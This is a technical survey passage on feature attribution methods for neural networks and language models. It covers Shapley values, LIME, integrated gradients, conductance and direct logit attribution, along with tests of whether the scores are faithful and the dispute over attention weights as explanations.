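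Shapley values, which come from game theory, also take into account what happens when other features are missing. Start from the reference input and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in some order. Each feature gets the change in the output at the moment it is switched. The Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. Since features that come before $i$ form a set $S$, one can write it as

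$$a_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $f(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ switched on. In any single order the changes add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so their averages do too, and Shapley values are complete.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds the popular SHAP method on this formula. It defines $f(S)$ as the model's average output over inputs that share the features in $S$, rather than using one reference input. For the boy sentence with "boy" missing, this would mean averaging over the words that could plausibly fill the gap. This average is hard to compute, so SHAP usually draws the missing features from other examples as if they were independent of the rest, which can produce sentences nobody would write. Calculating the scores exactly also requires an output for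 each of $2^n$ sets, so users estimate them from a sample of sets.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model that imitates the network near one input. For a sentence, it works as follows:

1. Create many copies of the sentence, each with a random set of words deleted.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original sentence and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
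4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, using at most $K$ words. Its coefficients are the scores.

With 5,000 copies, this took under 3 seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about 10 minutes per image for the Inception network. The scores revealed a problem in a text classifier that had 94% held-out accuracy at telling messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. But the scores describe the linear model, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear model that fits if the network is very nonlinear even near the input. They suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the altered copies.

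### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output and works backward. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the output itself. Each unit $k$ then divides its relevance $R_k$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

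$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

In this formula, $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $k$. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, so that the pixel scores sum to $f(x)$. Bach and colleagues stress that this requirement does not determine the scores, since many ways of dividing the relevance satisfy it. A common variant, the epsilon rule, adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but loses some relevance as a result.

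DeepLIFT, a related method, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and divides the differences among the inputs. Both methods need about as much computation as one gradient. According to Wang and colleagues' review of gradient methods, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, if one ignores the small number in the denominator.

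The costs of these methods grow very differently with the length of the input:

| Method | Computation for 10 words | Computation for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 1 gradient | 1 gradient |
| Relevance propagation | 1 backward pass | 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradients | 20 to 300 gradients |
| Occlusion | 11 forward passes | 1,001 forward passes |
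| LIME with 5,000 samples | at most 1,024 distinct sentences | 5,000 forward passes |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 forward passes | about $10^{301}$ forward passes |

### Two functions with the same scores

Two simple functions show how much attribution scores depend on the choice of method. Both take inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and we explain their output at (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the reference.

- OR: $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where either input alone is enough to bring the output to 1.
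- AND: $f = x_1 x_2$, where the output is 0 unless both inputs are present.

**Gradient.** At (1, 1) the sum in OR is 2, past the point where the function flattens at 1, so both slopes are 0. For AND, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$ and the slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, so both slopes are 1. Each input is 1 away from the reference, so gradient times input gives the same scores.

**Occlusion.** Deleting $x_1$ from OR leaves $f(0, 1) = 1$, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Deleting it from AND leaves $f(0, 1) = 0$, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. The scores for $x_2$ are the same by symmetry.

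**Integrated gradients.** The line from the reference to the input consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. On this line OR equals $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Its slope with respect to each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches ½ and 0 from then on, so the average is 0.5. For AND, the slope with respect to $x_1$ at $(\alpha, \alpha)$ is $\alpha$, and

$$\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

**Shapley values.** The two inputs can be added in either order. In OR, the input that comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input averages (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 over the two orders. In AND, the first input adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each input averages (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

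| Method | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each input a score of 0.5 for both OR and AND, so the user can't tell from the scores whether deleting one input would leave the output unchanged, as in OR, or reduce it to zero, as in AND. The gradient and occlusion do distinguish the two functions, but they give both inputs of OR a score of zero, although deleting both would change the output from 1 to 0. Neither method satisfies completeness, which requires the scores to sum to 1 here. They sum to 0 for OR and 2 for AND.

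The boy sentence may be an example of the OR case, since a model could take the verb's number from either "boy" or "holds". Deleting only one of them may then change nothing, and someone relying on occlusion would conclude that the model uses neither. Deleting both would reveal the redundancy. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients do not address interactions between features or the logic the network applies to them.

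LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the inputs. If it uses each of the four possible inputs once and halves the weight for each deleted feature, the weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and the fitted coefficients are ⅓ each for OR and ⅔ each for AND. If the weights fall off much faster, the coefficients approach the occlusion scores, because the case where both features are missing has almost no effect on the fit. With equal weights, the coefficients are ½ each for both functions. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make this kind of fit reproduce Shapley values exactly. Those weights force the linear model to match the original function when all features are present and when all are missing.

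Relevance propagation depends on how the network computes the function. For inputs that are not negative, these two networks both compute OR:

$$\text{Network A: } 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

$$\text{Network B: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

At (1, 1), the hidden unit of network A is 0, so under the epsilon rule it receives no relevance and neither do the inputs. In network B, the hidden units are 2 and 1, and they receive relevances of 2 and −1. The first passes 1 to each input and the second passes −½ to each, so both inputs score 0.5. (This leaves the networks' constants out of the denominators, as in the formula above.)

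Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect, because they think networks that compute the same function should receive the same scores. Integrated gradients meets this requirement. But a score that meets it cannot help a researcher find out whether a model works like network A or network B, and researchers have to answer that kind of question to support a claim about mechanism.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients use the line of points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The first input is smaller along this line, so it gets the whole score of 1. Shapley values give 0.5 to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

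Researchers have offered uniqueness theorems for both methods. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties, one of which is completeness, which they call "local accuracy". Sundararajan and colleagues argued from other axioms that integrated gradients is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four corrected versions. The theorems don't settle which method to use, since a user who doubts one set of axioms can choose another.

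The differences between methods come from nonlinearity. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider methods that are complete, give zero to features the model ignores, and score a sum of models by adding the scores for each model. They proved that on smooth functions, every such method equals the gradient times the distance from the reference, plus a remainder that comes from the function's curvature. For AND at (1, 1), the first term is 1 for each input and the remainder is −0.5, which is half the size of the first term.

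### Changing the reference input

The equal scores for OR and AND also depend on the reference. If the reference is (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 0), OR starts at 1 and stays there along the whole line, so both inputs score zero. AND starts at 0.25. Its slope with respect to each input rises from 0.5 to 1 along the line and averages 0.75. Each input moves by 0.5, so each score is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The two scores sum to 0.75, the change in the output.

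| Reference | OR at the reference | Scores for OR | AND at the reference | Scores for AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 and 0.375 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Average over all four combinations of 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 and 0.375 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in the first three rows. The last row uses SHAP's averages. For OR, the average output is 0.75 when neither input is known and 1 once either is known, so an input adds 0.25 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second.

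In the third row, $x_2$ has the same value in the reference as in the input, and its score for AND falls from 0.5 to 0. These methods give a score of zero to any feature that matches the reference. With a black reference image, for example, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the model's output depends on it being black.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. The input must lack signal because someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope until the model's score for "elephant" was zero, and the attribution scores would then partly reflect those changes. For text, they use vectors of zeros. No sentence corresponds to such an input, but they argue that zero is a natural limit because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

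For a question about grammatical number, a better reference may be another sentence, such as the boy sentence with "boys" in place of "boy". The scores then reflect the difference between the two nouns instead of everything about the word "boy". But only one word differs, so by completeness its score equals the entire change in the output, and the input scores add nothing to what running both sentences would show. This reference is useful for scoring internal units, because it can show which ones respond to the change and pass it on.

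A user can also avoid choosing a single reference. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token $v$ that could have stood at a given position $\mu$ in the prompt $p$:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(r \mid p \text{ with } v \text{ at } \mu)\; P(v \mid \text{rest of } p)}$$

The numerator is the probability the model gives to its response $r$, and the denominator is that response's average probability when the token is unknown. A negative score means the response would have been more likely on average with other tokens. Part of the word "Passage" scored negatively in a prompt for a small Llama model, and replacing the word with "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. The sum has one term for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 for GPT-2), and the calculation must be repeated for each position.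 Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven prompts and eight models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters.

### Scoring internal units

The same formulas work for a neuron, an attention head or any other internal unit, and this is what makes attribution a structural method. Gradient times input, for instance, becomes gradient times activation. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden units. Their score, conductance, follows the part of each input's score that flows through unit $y$, and adds up these parts:

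$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Computing this formula directly is slow. Shrikumar and colleagues moved the sum inside the integral, where the chain rule turns $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ into $dy/d\alpha$, the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the line:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

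To compute the attribution score for $y$, a researcher moves the input from the reference to its actual value in small steps. At each step, they multiply the slope of the output with respect to $y$ by the change in $y$ since the last step. They then add up the products.

The two networks for OR show how conductance differs from simpler scores. One of these scores, internal influence, averages the slope along the line without multiplying by the change in the activation.

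| Score at (1, 1) | Network A, only hidden unit | Network B, first hidden unit | Network B, second hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Internal influence | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Conductance | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The hidden unit's activation in network A falls from 1 to 0 along the line, which raises the output from 0 to 1. The activation is zero at (1, 1), so the first two scores are zero, although the whole change in output passes through this unit. Internal influence is negative because raising the activation would lower the output, but the activation fell. Conductance gives the unit the correct total of 1. In network B, the two conductances also sum to 1. Integrated gradients give 0.5 to each input in both networks, so only the internal scores show that the networks compute OR differently.

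Conductance is complete for a layer if every route from the input to the output passes through that layer. The neurons of a single MLP step in a transformer do not meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information around them. Their scores can therefore sum to much less or much more than the change in the output.

In the Inception image network, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that 5 to 10 of the 5,484 filters they scored accounted for the classification of a typical image. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applied Shrikumar and colleagues' version of conductance to a cross-encoder, a transformer that reads a query and a document together and scores how well they match. Conductance can be slow to compute. In Shrikumar and colleagues' experiment on a small network for handwritten digits, it took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 with 100, while DeepLIFT took about 15.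 They say better batching would reduce the time for conductance.

### Large language models

Researchers still use the older methods on current language models. Jantsch and colleagues applied the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients to Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the scores by deleting words, and integrated gradients did best of the three. They also tried attention weights, which some researchers read as importance scores because a forward pass already computes them. Attention weights cover only one of the ways a word can affect the output.

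For internal units, the cheapest method is direct logit attribution, which uses the fact that each component adds a vector to the residual stream. The model computes the logit of a word by taking the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector $t$ for that word, after rescaling. Leaving out the rescaling, a component that adds the vector $c$ to the stream at the final position therefore contributes

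$$a_c = c^\top t$$

directly to the logit. This requires only a forward pass and one dot product per component. But a component in an early layer may do most of its work by changing what later layers compute, and direct logit attribution misses all of that.

Activation patching captures those indirect effects, but it needs a forward pass for each component, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and about 14,000 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results more cheaply. Jantsch and colleagues' own method, layer-wise target propagation, starts with $t$ and carries it backward through the layers, replacing each nonlinear step with a linear approximation. The score of a component is then the dot product of its output with the version of $t$ that has arrived at its layer. They compared its running time on Llama-3.1-8B with those of activation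 patching and DePass, a 2025 method that splits each activation into separate contributions and carries them forward:

| Method | Short factual prompts | Reading-comprehension passages | Peak memory on the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 14.9 s | 5,371 s | 15.6 GB |
| DePass | 14.9 s | 5,452 s | 17.2 GB |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 5.0 s | 129 s | 17.5 GB |

The backward method was about three times as fast on short prompts and more than 40 times as fast on passages, but it used slightly more memory. Its approximations ignore some interactions between components, so it may be least reliable where components work together, as in a logical AND.

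Its scores are also not complete. Jantsch and colleagues measured the normalised gap between the sum of the input scores and the logit on 200 factual prompts. The average gap was 0.73 for their method, 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the gradient. Scores with gaps this large may still rank the words of a prompt usefully, but a user can't read them as shares of the output.

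## Testing whether attribution scores reflect the model

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four of them to one sentence that a BERT model had classified by sentiment. The word "eastwood" had the highest score under the gradient, the lowest under gradient times input and LIME, and a middling score under integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

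Some disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable because they measure different things, but a method can also fail to measure what its users want to know. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that nobody has the correct scores to check a method against, since anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need an attribution method. Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

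### Randomising the weights or the labels

The first test compares a method's scores for the trained network with its scores for a copy that has random weights. If the scores are the same, they can't depend on anything the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on several image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In Inception v3, they replaced the weights with random ones in 17 stages, from the output to the input.

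Besides the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the tests covered methods designed for images. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU. GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to score regions of the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies the results of these two methods.

The gradient and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised. For a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them to more than 95% training accuracy, which the networks could reach only by memorising the labels. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores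 to most of the digit.

The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers of Inception had been randomised, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. The outline remained because both methods multiply gradients by the input. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the gradient is (0.9, −0.2, 0.5, −0.7) in the trained network and (−0.4, 0.8, −0.6, 0.3) in the random one. The products are (0, 0, 0.5, −0.7) and (0, 0, −0.6, 0.3). Both maps highlight the two bright pixels, although both nonzero scores have changed sign. Comparing signed scores numerically is therefore safer than looking at the maps.

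Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of this multiplication by leaving it out of integrated gradients. Without it, the structural similarity between Inception's original maps and those for randomised networks fell by almost half. On a BERT sentiment classifier, the scores changed after randomisation with or without the multiplication, and their median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero. The researchers suggest that positive and negative values cancel when the scores for all the numbers in a word's vector are summed. They used only about ten examples of each kind, but their results show that a method that looks insensitive on images need not be insensitive on text.

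Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome also depends on the task. The digit is the only object in a picture of a handwritten digit, so a random network may respond to it just as a trained one does. The correct maps for the two networks would then look alike. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where the maps ought to differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but both photographs for a random network.

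The evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what the model learned. The plain gradient also passed, so the test doesn't favor either method. Passing is only weak evidence that a method's scores are accurate, because scores can change with the weights and still be wrong about which features matter.

### Deleting the features with the highest scores

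A more demanding test is to delete the features with the highest scores, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. With text, researchers call the effect of removing the top-scored words comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is how well those words preserve the output on their own. Papers differ on whether high or low scores are better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures how much of the output remains in both cases, so low comprehensiveness is better there.

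Deletion tests favour methods that resemble occlusion. Like occlusion, they can fail on redundant words such as "boy" and "holds", because deleting one may not change the output even if its score was right. Language models can also supply the deleted information from memory. The sentence-level study found that deletion had a limited effect on generated biographies, because models can write plausible text without the deleted source.

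A large drop is also hard to interpret, because a picture with grey holes or a sentence with missing words is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object, so the original network must have failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

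### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues built a test around this observation and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, where a larger drop counts in the method's favour.
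5. Compare the drop with that from random scores and from an edge detector, neither of which uses the model.

The first check of the procedure used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. A ranking that put those four last should do badly. But when features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

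On three image datasets, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random scores at every level of deletion. Averaging each method's scores over 15 noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) did not help. Squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, did far better than random scores.

Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the test no longer examines the original model. Suppose the original model gets the verb's number from "boy". If "boy" is removed from every sentence, a new model can learn to use "holds" instead, so we can't tell from its accuracy which word the original used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one and that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are gone. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR concerns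 which variables matter for a model's accuracy, whereas an attribution score is about one prediction.

A ranking can do better on ROAR by containing less information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an example with two independent yes/no features, the first of which is the label. If half of all models rely on the first feature and half on the second, and a method always gives the higher score to the one the model relies on, deleting the top feature removes the label only half the time. With a fixed ranking that puts the first feature on top for every model, deletion always removes the label. The fixed ranking therefore does better on ROAR, although it contains no information about the model.

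They found a similar effect in real images. Deleting one solid block destroys more information than deleting the same number of scattered pixels, because neighbouring pixels are similar and can stand in for one another. The table shows accuracy after retraining on photographs of birds, with both kinds of deletion chosen at random:

| Share of pixels deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
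| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Blurring a map of scores should therefore improve its ROAR result, because the top-scored pixels then form larger patches. Song and colleagues compared blurred and original maps across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion. Gaussian blurring lowered accuracy in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. Results were similar on ROAD, a later variant of the test. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't have added information about the model to the maps. The effect of larger patches may also help explain why the squared and variance scores did so well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that deleting pixels by these scores seemed to remove whole objects.

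Another remedy is to include inputs with deletions in the original model's training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) describe this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word at test time produces the kind of input it was trained on. Most existing models were not trained this way. The remedy also doesn't remove the problem of redundancy, since a model that is good at filling gaps can often infer the missing word from the others.

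### Soft deletion in language models

Deletion tests are still the usual way to compare attribution methods for large language models. For example, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method scored best in all 40 such comparisons on two datasets, and takes this as evidence that the method better captures the models' causal reasoning. The results are more direct evidence that the method's rankings better predict the effect of deletion.

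Some recent tests delete words at random instead of cutting off the list at a fixed point. If the scores $s_i$ lie between 0 and 1, the test keeps word $i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces its vector with zeros. Sufficiency is then

$$\frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move from those for the full input, and $\Delta_0$ is how far they move when every vector is zero. A value of 1 means that the kept words preserve the prediction completely. For comprehensiveness, the test keeps each word with probability $1 - s_i$ and reports $\Delta/\Delta_0$.

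Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method with higher average scores keeps more words and can look better for that reason alone. They demonstrated this with Llama-3.1-8B on movie reviews, where higher values are better on both measures:

| Source of the scores | Words kept on average | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
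|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chan's own method | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |

Random scores came second on sufficiency, well ahead of integrated gradients, because they kept more than four times as many words.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

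$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives the squares of these scores, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second only 1.07. With $\pi = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second. This turns the second method's scores back into 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so both methods get the same result.

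Huang and Chan repeated the comparison for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, on five datasets and with a second model, Mistral-7B. On both models, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency after the correction but still beat some real methods on comprehensiveness. The real methods generally had an advantage only when $\pi$ was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need many words of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Their own method had the best average comprehensiveness on both models but not the best sufficiency. They caution that text with some word vectors set to zero may still be unlike anything the model normally receives.

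### Planting a shortcut

All these tests lack a known right answer. Researchers can create one by training a model to rely on particular words, then check whether a method finds those words. Bastings and colleagues did this for sentiment and toxicity classifiers. They took examples from the original data, inserted artificial words that determined the label, and added these examples to the training set, making it 20% larger. In the simplest version, the label depended on which of two artificial words appeared. In a harder version, both words appeared and the label depended on their order.

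Before scoring any words, the researchers checked that the model had learned the shortcut. On test examples where only the artificial words predicted the label, every model trained with the shortcut reached at least 99.7% accuracy. Models trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in the text could have helped.

They then measured precision, the share of a method's top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut. These are results on short movie-review sentences, for BERT and for an LSTM:

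| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of each word's vector | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean of each word's vector | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

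The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce a word's many numbers to a single score, yet on BERT one finds nearly every shortcut and the other misses most of them. Gradient times input works extremely well on the LSTM but poorly on BERT. Using BERT's mask token instead of zeros as the reference for integrated gradients raised both precisions on BERT to 0.71, while increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. A recommendation to use integrated gradients should therefore specify the reference input and the kind of model.

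This test is the most informative one for someone looking for shortcuts, but its results may not carry over to other kinds of shortcut. On the LSTM, the gradient's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.51 when the shortcut changed from one word to an ordered pair of words. Even with perfect precision on the pair, the scores would identify the two words without showing that their order determined the label. Bastings and colleagues also trained only one model for each setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. It is best to plant a shortcut that resembles the suspected one, using the same kind of model.

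### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights have been the subject of the longest argument about whether scores reflect a model. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer. The network computes a vector $h_t$ for each word, and the attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights summing to one. The prediction is

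$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Neither expectation was well supported. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients on long movie reviews and only about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. In a simpler model that did not mix information between words, it was about 0.65 on both datasets.

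They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but gave almost the same prediction. One negative review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and the model put most of its attention on "waste". When the attention was moved to other words, mainly "was", the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

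This can happen because a recurrent network passes information along the sentence, so the vectors at "waste" and "was" may both reflect the reviewer's opinion. If $\theta \cdot h_t$ is −4.6 at both words, any division of the weight between them gives $\sigma(-4.6) = 0.01$. Jain and Wallace's experiment therefore shows that a large weight on a word is not enough to establish that the prediction depended on that word, but it does not show that the weights are arbitrary.

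Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The reviews averaged 179 words and the new weights had to preserve only a single number, so it is unsurprising that other weights could do so. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not invalidate the first, because attention may provide an explanation without being the only one.

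They first checked whether the models needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On the two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell by less than 0.01. They excluded those datasets, arguing that attention can't explain much where a model does as well without it. They also trained eight models from different random starting weights. The attention patterns were quite stable on short movie reviews, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that the alternative attention weights Jain and Wallace had found there looked less remarkable.

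Next they trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. Such models existed, but their attention was less extreme than the weights from the separate searches. To find out whether those weights were equally informative, Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed them in a simple classifier that sees each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Weights in the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
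|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did better than equal weights on all four datasets, so they hold information about which words are useful for the task. The alternative weights did much worse than the originals on three datasets but just as well on anemia, so the original weights were not uniquely useful there. Jain and Wallace, however, had asked about what determined the first model's prediction, and a word can be useful to a second classifier without having determined that prediction. The two papers are therefore largely compatible.

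Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that when a trained alternative attends to different words, people can tell whether its explanation is valid or misleading only if they already know which explanations are plausible for the data. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train such alternatives for question answering and inference tasks, so they may be easy to find mainly in simple classification. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side has definitive theoretical support.

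Transformers have many attention heads in many layers, so results from a single attention layer don't directly apply to them. Naim and Asher (2024) argue in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that the formal case against using attention to explain transformers is mistaken, and they propose isolating the part of the attention weights that affects the output. In Huang and Chan's corrected tests, raw attention from the last layer beat random scores on average sufficiency for both language models. On comprehensiveness, it was slightly worse than random for one model and slightly better for the other.

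## What a correctly computed attribution score leaves undetermined

An attribution score can be correct by its method's definition and still not answer the user's question. For a model with one feature, a reference of 0 and an input of 1, completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, so SHAP, integrated gradients and every other complete method give the same number. Both $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 4x - 3x^2$ go from 0 to 1, so the feature's score is 1 in both cases. But the slopes at the input are 1 and −2, so raising the feature to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.77.

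Three more functions are counterexamples to other common readings of a score:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
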